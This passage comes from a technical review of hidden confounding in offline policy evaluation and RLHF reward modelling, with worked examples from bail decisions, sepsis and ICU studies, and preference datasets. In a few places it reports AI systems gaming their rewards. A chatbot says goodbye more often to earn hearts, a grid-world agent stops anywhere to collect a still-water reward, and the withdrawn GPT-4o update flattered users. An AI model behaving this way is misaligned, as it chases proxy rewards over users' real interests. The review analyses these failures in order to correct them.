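Rose and colleagues kept the real patients' characteristics but simulated obesity and the outcomes from the fitted models, so they knew that the true ψ₀ was exactly 1.59. Over 1,000 datasets, the average estimate was 1.47 without the correction and 1.54 with it, and coverage rose from 81% to 95%. The correction removed only a little more than half of the bias, even though the priors were centred on the values that had generated the data.

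Rose and colleagues point out that the priors do not need to be centred on the truth, as long as the truth is not in their tails. But a developer with an ordinary log cannot tell whether the truth is in the tails. Rose and colleagues also say that the method cannot be applied directly to "direct-search" methods, which look for the rule with the highest estimated value instead of fitting a regression for the gain. Training a language model to maximise a reward is closer to direct search, although the reward model is a kind of regression.

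### Bail decisions with most of the record hidden

*Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation* (Jung, Shroff and colleagues, 2020) presents a Bayesian version of the analysis and applies it to bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the defendant without payment or require bail. The paper's log covers 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences in a large city between 2010 and 2015, and records 64 features of each case and defendant. Jung and colleagues estimated how many defendants would miss court under algorithms that release everyone whose predicted risk of missing court is below a given threshold.

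The log already contains the outcome when the algorithm and the judge agree about a defendant, so the analyst has to estimate it only when they disagree. Judges see things the record leaves out, so the people they released may be more reliable than their records suggest, and the people they detained may be less reliable.

Jung and colleagues begin by reducing the 64 features to three predictions for each defendant: the chance of missing court if released, the chance of missing court if bail is required, and the chance that the judge requires bail. They sort the defendants by the first prediction and divide them into K groups of equal size. Within each group,

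log-odds of missing court if released = a + b × (first prediction) + c × u

where u is the defendant's unrecorded trait, with a standard normal prior. There are two similar equations, one for missing court if bail is required and one for the judge's decision. Each group has its own coefficients, but the prior for each group is centred on the values for the group below it, so the coefficients tend to change gradually. The model also requires u to have a positive effect in all three equations. A trait that makes a judge more likely to require bail therefore always makes the defendant more likely to miss court.

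This grouping lets the hidden trait matter more for some defendants than for others, which a single δ cannot do. The analyst also skips the usual step of stating how strong the confounder might be. According to Jung and colleagues, the form of the model supplies that information, especially the number of groups, with fewer people per group corresponding to more confounding. They acknowledge that the intervals will be poor if the model of confounding is unreasonable.

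They chose the group size using synthetic data. They drew a judge's decision and both possible outcomes for every defendant from models fitted to the real log, so they knew exactly how each algorithm would perform. They then hid features to act as the confounder, leaving only age in one version, age and gender in another, and age, gender and the number of past missed court dates in the third. With 1,000 defendants per group, the model's intervals contained the true results in all three versions and were widest when only age remained.

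Jung and colleagues compared this with their earlier method from 2017, which assumes a binary confounder and uses no prior. That method tries every confounder that at most doubles the odds of bail and the odds of missing court, and reports the lowest and highest results. They then repeated the sweep with the limit raised to triple the odds. The 2017 method's ranges often missed the truth and were about equally wide in all three versions, even though far more was hidden in the first than in the third.

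Some of the Bayesian model's advantage probably comes from allowing a stronger confounder. Its prior for the coefficient c in the lowest-risk group is the positive half of a standard normal distribution, so a value of 1 is not unusual. At that value, the odds of missing court differ by a factor of 7.4 between defendants one standard deviation above and below the average on u. The sweep stopped at a factor of 3. With a higher limit, its ranges might also have included the true values, but they would have been wider. Jung and colleagues accept that an analyst could tune the sweep for each dataset, but they consider the need to do so its main drawback.

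But they tuned the Bayesian model too, on data where they knew the truth. Using the same group size on the real log assumes that whatever judges noticed but did not write down, such as a defendant's manner or a relative in the courtroom, behaves like the recorded features. The choice of group size may matter less than the paper implies, since the results on the real log were similar with 5, 10 and 100 groups. In that case, the priors on the effects of u and the assumption of gradual change probably shaped much of the results, and the paper gives less guidance on how to justify those.

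The synthetic data also suited the Bayesian model. Jung and colleagues generated the data from logistic regressions, in which each hidden feature shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, and the model has a similar form. They used only three datasets and tested many release thresholds on each. All the thresholds in a dataset shared the same defendants, so three successes are weak evidence of how often the intervals would fail.

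On the real log, judges released 69% of defendants, and 13% of all defendants missed court. The ordinary estimate of missed court dates fell below the whole sensitivity interval for algorithms that would release almost everyone, and above it for algorithms that would require bail from almost everyone. The signs of these differences follow from the assumption that u affects judges and defendants in the same direction. Some algorithms still appeared to release more people than the judges did, with fewer missed court dates, but nobody has tested one in practice.

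The intervals widened as the algorithms moved away from what judges already did. The same should happen in AI training, because a policy close to the behaviour policy mostly takes actions whose results are in the log. Training against a reward model moves a chatbot away from the logged responses, toward those where the result depends most on assumptions about the confounder.

### Models that fit the same log and disagree

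In the antidepressant and bail studies, people specified the model of the confounder. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024) instead train neural networks to produce several such models. They use "world" to mean a complete account of how a log might have arisen, including a distribution for the hidden variable z, a behaviour policy that depends on z, and rules for how z affects what happens next. A world is compatible if it reproduces the log. In the approval example, each of the nine draws is a compatible world.

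Compatible worlds can disagree about the value of an action under a new policy, and Pace and colleagues call this disagreement delphic uncertainty. Let Q be the value of an action, w the world, and θ the parameters of a network fitted within that world. The total variance of Q is then

Var(Q) = E_w[ E_θ[Var(Q | θ, w)] + Var_θ(E[Q | θ, w]) ] + Var_w( E_θ[E[Q | θ, w]] )

The first part is the randomness of outcomes, which remains even when the world and its parameters are known exactly. The second comes from having limited data to estimate θ. The third is delphic uncertainty.

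In the approval example, sampling error belongs to the second part and shrinks as the log grows. The spread of the nine corrected gaps is delphic uncertainty, which a larger log does not reduce. The formula is a standard identity that holds for any distribution over worlds, so it gives no reason to prefer one distribution to another.

To learn a policy, Pace and colleagues subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action:

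penalised value = ordinary value − λ × (variance across worlds)

A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. The method adds the penalty to conservative Q-learning, a standard algorithm that already lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log. The penalty lowers the value in proportion to the disagreement, whereas a worst-case method would use the lowest value in any allowed world.

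In a small example with three actions, the average logged rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The first and third actions look good only because people chose them when the hidden context favoured them. If someone chose without knowing the context, the averages would be 0.41, 0.5 and 0.41, so the second action is best. From 5,000 logged choices, an ordinary learner estimated 0.59, 0.47 and 0.59, each with an uncertainty of 0.02, and would choose the first or third action. The trained worlds gave average estimates of 0.46, 0.53 and 0.59, with delphic uncertainties of 0.29, 0.02 and 0.28.

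The estimate for the third action was still 0.59, far from the true 0.41. The policy avoided that action because its estimated value varied between worlds, not because the method had corrected the estimate. A developer could use such a penalty to steer a chatbot away from doubtful kinds of response, but not to measure how good those responses are.

### Sepsis and intensive care

Pace and colleagues first tested the method on simulated patients with sepsis. The hidden variable z was diabetes, which 20% of the patients had. The log came from a near-optimal policy that took diabetes status as an input, with 10% of its actions chosen at random. They measured the strength of confounding by Γ, the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same action in the same recorded state for two values of z.

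Delphic uncertainty grew with Γ and did not shrink with more data. It was highest for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, which are the only treatment in the simulator whose effect depends on diabetes. These are the average returns at Γ = 46, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Learning by trial and error in the simulator | 67.8 |
| Copying the logged actions | 38.5 |
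| Conservative Q-learning | 31.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning with the delphic penalty | 54.9 |
| The same, using the lowest value in any world | 18.1 |
| The same penalty, using only worlds with Γ of at most 46 | 32.7 |

The penalty helped a great deal, and using the lowest value was far too cautious. The last row is harder to explain, because adding correct information about the confounder made the policy much worse. Pace and colleagues had trained ten worlds, but only two were left after they discarded those with confounding stronger than the true level. With only those two, the penalty was hardly better than none.

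They attribute this to a poorer estimate of the uncertainty, which is plausible, since two networks are very few for estimating a variance. The good result may also have depended on worlds with too much confounding, which made the policy more cautious in useful places. Testing two worlds chosen at random would have helped to separate these explanations. In either case, eight of the ten worlds contradicted a fact about the simulator, so their spread did not accurately describe what the confounder might be.

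The second test used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays at Bern University Hospital. Each hour, the policy chose whether to give fluids, vasopressors, both or neither to avoid circulatory failure. Pace and colleagues hid up to 14 recorded variables from the learner, then estimated how well each policy would do using an evaluation method that had access to the hidden variables.

| Hidden variables | Γ | Copying doctors | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
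|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of about 1 point. With strong confounding, the penalty improved the policy by 2 to 6 points. With nothing hidden, it made no clear difference, so it did little harm in this test. When all 14 variables were hidden, ordinary Q-learning lost 8.9 points and the penalty recovered 2.9 points. No method could have recovered the whole loss, because hiding a variable such as the patient's age also removes information that a good treatment policy would use.

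The scores are estimates from the same hospital's records, and no patient received treatment from these policies. The evaluation also cannot account for anything the hospital never recorded, so even the row with nothing hidden may contain confounding. Six doctors also compared the policies' suggestions for simulated patients without knowing where each suggestion came from. With all 14 variables hidden, they preferred the penalised policy to copying about 58% of the time, and ordinary Q-learning to copying 41% of the time. The doctors agreed with each other only 66% of the time, so their preferences are weak support for the penalised policy.

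### Why a few networks are not a prior

In Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis, an analyst can defend a prior with a survey or an earlier study, but the trained worlds have no comparable justification. They differ in the number of dimensions of z (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16) and in the variance of its prior (1, 0.1 or 0.01). Neither setting corresponds to a belief about diabetes or doctors. A smaller variance does not necessarily mean a weaker confounder, since a network can multiply a small z by a large weight.

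Training then fits networks to the log within each of these settings, but many different worlds fit equally well. The one a network learns depends on its architecture, starting point and training objective. Pace and colleagues used 10 worlds for sepsis and 15 for intensive care because adding more barely changed the average uncertainty. This shows only that more networks of the same kind would give a similar result, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

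"Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding" also predicts that the worlds compatible with a log will agree when there is no confounding. But it illustrates delphic uncertainty with two worlds that produce the same log, one with a confounder and one without, so a complete set of compatible worlds would disagree even about an unconfounded log. If trained networks do agree, it is because training favours some explanations over others. The objective penalises networks for inferring much about the hidden confounder z, so they tend to ignore z when it doesn't improve the fit.

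Sequences of decisions provide some evidence about the confounder z. If a patient's diabetes influences every treatment, the choices made for that patient are correlated, and a network can detect the correlation. The same is true of a long conversation with an expert user. A log of single comparisons by anonymous raters contains no such correlation, so delphic uncertainty could be much less informative there.

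The values of Γ in these tests are also not comparable with the Λ of the marginal sensitivity model. Suppose half of all patients have a hidden trait, and doctors give a drug to 90% of those with the trait and 30% of those without. Γ is the largest ratio between the two groups' probabilities of the same decision. Here it is 7, because doctors withhold the drug from 70% of patients without the trait and 10% of those with it. Λ compares each group's odds of getting the drug with the odds for patients overall. Overall, 60% of patients get the drug, which is odds of 1.5, and patients with the trait have odds of 9, so Λ is 6. Namkoong and colleagues limit the odds ratio between the two groups, which they also call Γ, and here it is 21.

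Γ is also a maximum over every state and action. Pace and colleagues estimated it for the hospital data by dividing patients into five levels of severity and taking the largest ratio they found. One rare combination can therefore determine the result, and a Γ of about 200 does not mean that doctors' decisions typically differed by nearly that much.

### When the prior or the model is badly wrong

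None of these tests included a prior that was far from the truth. A rough calculation from the equations of the one-stage simulation by Rose and colleagues suggests that if the prior on U's effect had been centred on 1 instead of 2, the correction would have removed half the bias, and about 82% of patients would have received the best treatment. That is worse than treating nobody, but much better than ignoring U.

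If the prior had been centred on −2, the correction would have doubled the bias. The rule would then have been right for about 13% of patients, compared with 52.8% without correction. With the narrow priors, the 95% interval for ψ₀ would have run from roughly −0.1 to 2.5 and missed the true value of −1.

A developer could easily make this kind of mistake with a preference log. The approval example assumed that knowledgeable users approve more often because they ask clearer questions, but they might instead approve less often because they notice more errors. The log is consistent with both assumptions, yet with p₁ − p₀ at 0.3, changing δ from 0.3 to −0.3 moves the corrected gap from 0.06 to 0.24.

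The tests also used models whose form was right or nearly right, and the wrong form can make a correction wrong even when the prior is accurate. Suppose knowledgeable users approve of technical answers 40 points more often than other users do, and of plain answers 40 points less often. Knowledgeable users make up half of all users, 65% of those who got technical answers and 35% of those who got plain ones. The logs then overstate average approval of both styles by the same amount, so the logged gap of 0.15 is the true average gap. A developer who correctly estimated δ as 0.4 from technical answers alone, and assumed that it applied to both styles, would subtract 0.12 from the gap and conclude that style hardly matters.

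A better masking test would have colleagues who had not seen the data choose the priors. A company could record several traits of its raters, such as expertise, age and reasons for asking, and hide one at a time. The colleagues would choose priors for each trait from general knowledge and published studies. The company could then count how often the 95% intervals contained the result of the analysis that included the trait.

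Repeating this test for many traits and many logs would give an estimate of coverage across real problems, using priors that people had to choose. The tests would still include only traits that raters can report. Reasons that nobody thinks to ask about could affect choices more strongly than any of these traits, and in a different way.

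## Evidence from preference data and annotators

Priors for a reward model have to describe how much a hidden trait changes people's judgements and how unevenly people with that trait are spread across the prompts and responses in the log. Preference datasets provide some evidence about the first and much less about the second.

### Raters with different aims

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a causal model in which the treatment is a prompt with its two responses, and the outcome is the rater's verdict. Each rater privately assigns a reward to each response, and the difference between the rewards determines the verdict. A variable C describes the rater, for example their expertise or aim. If raters write their own prompts, C affects both the prompts and the rewards, so it is a confounder. Assigning prompts at random removes C's effect on the prompts.

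Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with a chatbot. Some of its raters mostly asked for assistance and chose the more helpful answer. Others wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing cases, such as which answer to a harmful prompt a rater focused on helpfulness would choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary ρ, the share of comparisons in which the rater's aim matches the type of prompt. At ρ = 0.5 aim and prompt type are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always match, as in the original dataset.

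They made six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with ρ from 0.5 to 1, and trained three reward models on each. All three received the rater's aim and a numerical summary of the text from Llama-3-8B, an open language model. The base model simply added the aim to its other inputs. The multihead model first reduced the text to a shared set of features, then used a separate output for each aim to score them. The adversarial model added a second network that tried to guess the aim from the shared features, and training penalised features that made the guess easy. This discouraged the model from using the type of prompt as a shortcut. The table gives the percentage of unseen comparisons that each model predicted correctly:

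| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 68.4 |

At ρ = 1, all three models had just below 55% accuracy on mismatched comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial model had lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, while its accuracy on matched comparisons had risen. A developer who tested the model on held-out data from the original log would see only matched comparisons, so the model would appear to have improved.

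The adversarial design helped at ρ = 0.9, when 3,000 of the 30,000 training comparisons were mismatched, but not at ρ = 1, when none were. If we treat prompt type as the action, ρ = 0.9 corresponds to Λ = 9 in the marginal sensitivity model, and ρ = 1 to an infinite Λ.

The models received each rater's aim as an input, so the confounder was not actually hidden. They failed at ρ = 1 for lack of overlap, since no rater in the log who focused on helpfulness had judged a harmful prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually don't know raters' aims. The dataset would suit a masking test, in which an analyst hides the aims, draws them from priors, and compares the result with a model that receives them. The benchmark for mismatched comparisons would still depend on synthetic labels.

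### Features that occur together

A reward model can also go wrong when two features of the responses are strongly correlated, even if no trait of the raters is involved. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts whose responses are scored for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one-quarter truthfulness and three-quarters instruction-following, then built training sets of 15,000 comparisons in which the correlation between the two features was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

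The hardest test used only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% at zero correlation to 62.0%, 59.7% and 57.8% as the correlation rose. On unseen pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so an ordinary sample from it would be close to the third case.

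Informative pairs, in which the two features favour different responses, become rarer as the features become more correlated. If the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, such pairs make up half of the data at zero correlation but only 14% at a correlation of 0.9. Because they still occur, collecting more data would eventually provide enough of them. A Monte Carlo analysis would also include the uncertainty caused by their rarity, without any prior, as long as it retrains the reward model on each resample of the log.

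### How much depends on hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF without giving the reward models the raters' aims. They measured how well each model predicted judgements of helpfulness and how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to bypass chatbots' safeguards.

| Training data | Correct on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
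| Helpfulness judgements | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness judgements | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both, with the aim hidden | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The combined model is a compromise that neither group of raters would have chosen. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always rank responses correctly by their average value to people from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data on every pair. The reason is the same as in the Pell Grant example. Standard training does recover the right order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response.

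Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. A wide distribution means the judgment probably depends on something missing from the model's inputs. When they compared responses by the bottom 1% of each distribution, one version of the model ranked the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1% with average scores. Like the penalty in the intensive-care study, this method makes a policy more cautious without correcting the estimate.

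The method also estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from hidden context. In a version that assumes normal distributions, the shares were 11% for helpfulness data, 23% for harmlessness data and 47% for the combined data. These shares look useful for setting a prior. At 11%, hidden context typically shifts a score by about a third as much as differences between responses do. At 47%, the two effects are about equal.

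But a second version, which allows distributions of any shape over a fixed set of scores, gave 37%, 47% and 59% for the same data. Both versions gave higher estimates of hidden context when the aims were mixed, but their estimates for the helpfulness data differed by a factor of more than three. A developer could therefore use the shares to compare datasets, but would need a prior wide enough to cover both versions. Neither version shows whether hidden context also influences which responses people see, which would make it a confounder.

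### Who gives feedback

Records from deployed chatbots show large differences in who rates answers and when. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites deployments in which users rated between 0.5% and 5% of answers, with rates 10 to 30 times higher for some topics than for others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) uses whether users copy an answer as its signal. Users often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, even one they enjoy, so the absence of copying is weak evidence about quality.

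*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot based on Llama 3.1. Its developers trained models to predict five user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, which were the most reliable, and used them only to select training examples. They describe using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

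If the log records what makes some answers more likely to get a rating, the developer can reweight the ratings, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Suppose users rate 10% of medical answers and 1% of cooking answers. Each medical rating then gets a weight of 10 and each cooking rating a weight of 100, so both topics count in proportion to their real use.

The same correction works for comparisons. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, assume that a log records a comparison only when a customer has come across both items. They estimate each item's chance of being available to the customer, π, from its recorded features, and weight a comparison of items j and k by

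1 / (π_j × π_k)

If item A has a 50% chance of being available and items B and C each have a 10% chance, a comparison of A with B gets a weight of 20, and a comparison of B with C gets 100. When Chen, Fuh and Tsai applied the method to purchases from an online wine retailer, it gave better recommendations than a benchmark based on popularity. They counted a pair as recorded when a customer had bought one kind of wine but not the other, so the estimated chances reflect taste as well as availability. A chatbot developer could record the probabilities instead of estimating them, because its own system generates the pairs.

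Neither version of the weighting removes the bias if dissatisfied users are more likely to rate an answer than satisfied users asking about the same topic. In a simulation by Morandi and Viswanathan, 62.5% of answers were good, but only 26.2% of the ratings were positive. Weighting by topic raised the estimated share of good answers to 37.9%.

### Priors on who responds

Published attempts to apply sampled priors to a reward model are hard to find. The study by Morandi and Viswanathan appears to be the closest, although it addresses a selection effect instead of confounding and estimates only the average quality of a chatbot's answers. Its Bayesian model places priors on how often satisfied users give a thumbs-up and on how much more likely dissatisfied users are to give a thumbs-down.

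Suppose 1,000 conversations receive 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. If 400 users were satisfied, then 10% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users responded. If 625 were satisfied, then 6.4% of satisfied users and 16% of dissatisfied users responded, so dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to respond. Both explanations fit the log exactly, so any preference between them has to come from a prior.

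Morandi and Viswanathan took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They grouped the prompts into 18 topics, discarded about half of the answers because they fitted no topic, and simulated biased ratings for the rest. With vague priors on the response rates, the estimate was 30.0%, and the 95% interval of 14.0% to 52.7% did not contain the true value of 62.5%. With informative priors, the estimate was 54.8%, with an interval of 37.6% to 72.0%. The interval from the informative priors contained the true value in all 50 repeats of the simulation, but it was typically about 40 percentage points wide, and its centre was too low in 45 of them.

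The priors were unusually accurate. The prior for the thumbs-up rate among satisfied users was centred at 7%, the average rate in the simulation. In the main run, users gave a thumbs-up to about 4.4% of answers, and dividing that by 7% gives 62%, almost exactly the right answer. The prior on the ratio was centred at 2.5, which on its own implies an estimate of about 47%. This is why the combined estimate was lower.

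With other simulated biases, the same priors sometimes made the estimate less accurate. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the raw average was off by 2.5 points and the corrected estimate by 12.5. When dissatisfied users were up to 30 times as likely to respond, the correction reduced the error from 43 points to 12.9.

Once the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down are known, each possible response ratio corresponds to exactly one level of chatbot quality, so a prior on one is also a prior on the other. Morandi and Viswanathan, however, say that these priors describe only users' behaviour and contain no information about quality. For real deployments, they suggest centring the priors by assuming that half the users are satisfied. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, this gives a thumbs-up rate of 10% among satisfied users and a ratio of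 2. Putting these numbers back into the model returns the assumed 50%, as it would with any other counts. The log can therefore show differences between topics but has little influence on the overall estimate. A developer would do better to ask a random sample of users for a rating and estimate the response rates from their answers.

### Raters who share conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that a rater's state while working may be another hidden influence. They hypothesize that stress or distressing material could gradually change which answers raters prefer. They propose predictions, an audit and a pilot study, but do not measure such an effect. They also note that most public evidence of strain among these workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking chatbot answers.

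In their model, a rater in state s prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

and the reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states in the log. If states vary independently around a stable preference, they act much like label noise. If many raters spend months under the same pressure, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels would not remove the shift.

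A rater's state is a confounder only if it also affects which responses the rater judges. That could happen if a company gives its most distressing prompts to teams that are already under strain. If the company assigns prompts at random, a shift shared by all raters still distorts the labels, but a correction based on differences in who saw which response would not detect it.

Shared conditions also reduce the information in a log by making raters' errors correlated. If any two raters' errors have correlation c, n raters provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With 1,000 raters and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 91. At that correlation, even a million raters would provide no more information than 100 independent ones. Checking whether raters agree does not reveal this problem, because a shared shift makes them agree more.

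A developer could test the hypothesis by showing the same comparisons to raters on different teams, at random times early and late in their shifts. The differences in their choices would give a prior for the size of the effect. Logs often contain timestamps but rarely workloads, breaks or earlier tasks, so most developers would have to collect this information separately.

### How a reward error reaches the policy

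Training does not pass reward errors on to the policy in proportion to their size. In a common form of RLHF, the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × (divergence of π from π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this stage of training and the divergence measures how far π has moved from it. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, which requires r − β ln(π/π_ref) to be the same for every response. Therefore

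π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

If the reward model overestimates a response by b and makes no other errors, the odds of that response are exp(b/β) times what they should be. With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4. Suppose a correct reward model would produce a policy that gives a certain kind of answer 5% of the time. The same error of 0.2 then has very different effects, depending on β:

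| β | Factor on the odds | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 74% |

In the invented log of experts and lay users, the reward model scored technical answers 1.1 points ahead when it should have scored them 0.6 behind, an error of about 1.7. Even at β = 1, this error would make the odds of a technical answer more than five times too high.

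Han and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real chatbot. In their training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The chatbot used "bye" in 0.72% of responses before it was trained to earn hearts, in 2.0% when hearts had a small weight in training, and in 2.8% when hearts had a larger weight. From the first figure to the last, the odds rose by a factor of about 4, which would correspond to an extra reward of 1.4β under the formula. The comparison is rough because Han and colleagues used a different training method and several rewards at once.

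A user's intention to leave is a plausible confounder because it prompts both a farewell from the chatbot and a heart from the user. The reward model's input included up to ten turns of the conversation, which provided some evidence of that intention, but in one example it gave a high score to a goodbye when the user had just said hello. In a randomised test, the more heavily trained chatbot received 28% more hearts, so part of the link between its friendlier style and users' reactions was causal. However, its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

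Errors can also differ between training runs. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, used small grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and is still when it stops, so in successful attempts still water coincides with reaching the goal. A reward model can learn to reward still water, and the agent can then earn that reward by stopping anywhere. In a version with lava to avoid, standard training gave an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 across five runs, because some runs learned the wrong feature. A method that collected more informative comparisons averaged 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0. A Monte Carlo analysis that retrains the reward model should therefore also vary the random seed, or it will miss this variation.

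### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it later withdrew, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to training. According to OpenAI, this and the update's other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good, and OpenAI released it.

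OpenAI's accounts don't establish that this was a case of hidden confounding. They omit who clicked, which conversations people rated, and how the model would have behaved without the new signal. OpenAI had also tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. If the company chose those users at random, their approval was an effect of the model and not of which people used it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an earlier analysis of preference data in which people tended to favour responses that matched their own views, a preference that correcting for confounding would not remove.

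### Intervals before and after optimisation

A reward model's error can be much larger for the chatbot it is used to train than for the current chatbot, because training favours responses that the reward model overestimates. An interval for the average quality of the current chatbot's answers may therefore be a poor guide to the reward model's accuracy for the trained chatbot.

Suppose that, across a very large number of response types, true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The errors cancel for the current chatbot, so the reward model estimates its average quality correctly. If a new policy is trained with β = 0.1, the formula for π implies that average true quality and average error each rise by 0.2²/β = 0.4. The estimated improvement is then 0.8, twice the real one. An interval of 0.05 on either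 side of the estimate could therefore be accurate for the current chatbot but far too narrow for the new policy.

A simple Monte Carlo correction does not solve this. If the analyst draws errors from a prior with mean zero and subtracts them from the scores, the estimates spread out but stay centred on 0.8, because the procedure does not account for how training favoured these responses because of their scores. A Bayesian analysis that also has a prior on true quality would halve each score in this example and give the correct improvement of 0.4, but only because the prior contains the correct ratio of real variation to error.

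The analyst can also simulate the whole process, drawing a true reward and a confounder from the priors in each run. The analyst then generates an artificial log, trains a reward model on it, optimises a policy, and compares that policy's true value with the reward model's estimate. The gaps across many runs show how much optimisation usually exaggerates the improvement. The result still depends on the priors, but it accounts for the effect of optimisation, which an interval for a fixed policy does not.

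### A Monte Carlo analysis of a reward model

The developer would need priors for at least these quantities:

| Quantity | Data that could inform it |
|---|---|
| Share of raters with the hidden trait, for each type of prompt and pair | A survey of a random sample of raters |
| Effect of the trait on verdicts, for each feature of a response | Verdicts on the same pairs from raters with and without the trait |
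| Chance that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond | Requests for ratings from a random sample of users |
| Shift shared by raters in the same team | Repeats of the same comparisons across teams and times |
| Spread of true quality across kinds of response | Expert reviews of a random sample of responses |

For each draw from these priors, the developer fills in the trait for every comparison and retrains the reward model. In the invented log, experts made 90% of the comparisons between technical and plain answers. They chose the technical answer 80% of the time, while lay users chose it 30% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a rater who chose the technical answer has a 0.72/(0.72 + 0.03) = 96% chance of being an expert, and a rater who chose the plain answer has a 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07) = 72% chance. The developer labels each comparison's rater as expert or lay at random with these probabilities,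 retrains, and averages the predictions over a population with 10% experts. This gives the correct win rate of 35% for the technical answer.

The result depends heavily on the first row of the table. Suppose the developer believes that experts made only half of these comparisons, but still assumes that expertise adds 50 points to the win rate. To match the observed 75%, experts must choose the technical answer 100% of the time and lay users 50% of the time. Averaging over the population gives 55%, so the reward model would still put technical answers ahead.

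Kobalczyk and van der Schaar computed the numerical summaries of the text once, then trained only a small network on them. The developer could do the same to make thousands of repetitions practical. The large model's representation of the text would then be the same in every draw, so the analysis would miss any errors that come from it.

The developer can then apply each corrected reward model to a fixed set of responses from the current chatbot, weight the responses by exp(r/β), and record how often the preferred kind of answer changes. This shows which of the policy's choices depend on the priors. The developer would need the fuller simulation, in which each run has its own log and its own optimised policy, to estimate how much the policy improves on the current chatbot.

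### Where the analysis breaks

Text has too many features to write a separate prior for each. Ten traits and twenty features would need 200 priors for the traits' effects, and more if those effects differ between topics. The developer has to choose a few features, such as technical style, length and agreement with the user, and assume that the hidden trait affects people's judgements only through them. Optimisation can then favour a feature that is missing from the list. In the study by Han and colleagues, the chatbot learned to say goodbye, even though length hardly changed and the developers had made sure that the reward model did not simply favour longer answers.

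Missing overlap is harder to deal with. At ρ = 1, the HH-RLHF models were given every rater's aim and still did little better than guessing on mismatched comparisons. Drawing the aims from a prior would give them less information. Developers would have to specify in the priors how people focused on helpfulness judge harmful prompts, so the result for those prompts would come from their opinion, not the log. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend changing how developers collect data instead. For example, raters could explain their choices and compare responses that differ in only one feature.

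Resampling also becomes unreliable when raters share conditions. The usual method treats raters as independent, so the developer has to resample whole teams or sites instead. With only five teams, this gives a poor estimate of how much teams vary. If one contractor supplied every label in the same month, there is only one group to resample, and the estimated size of the shared shift has to come entirely from the prior.

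## Evidence from demonstrations and operator decisions

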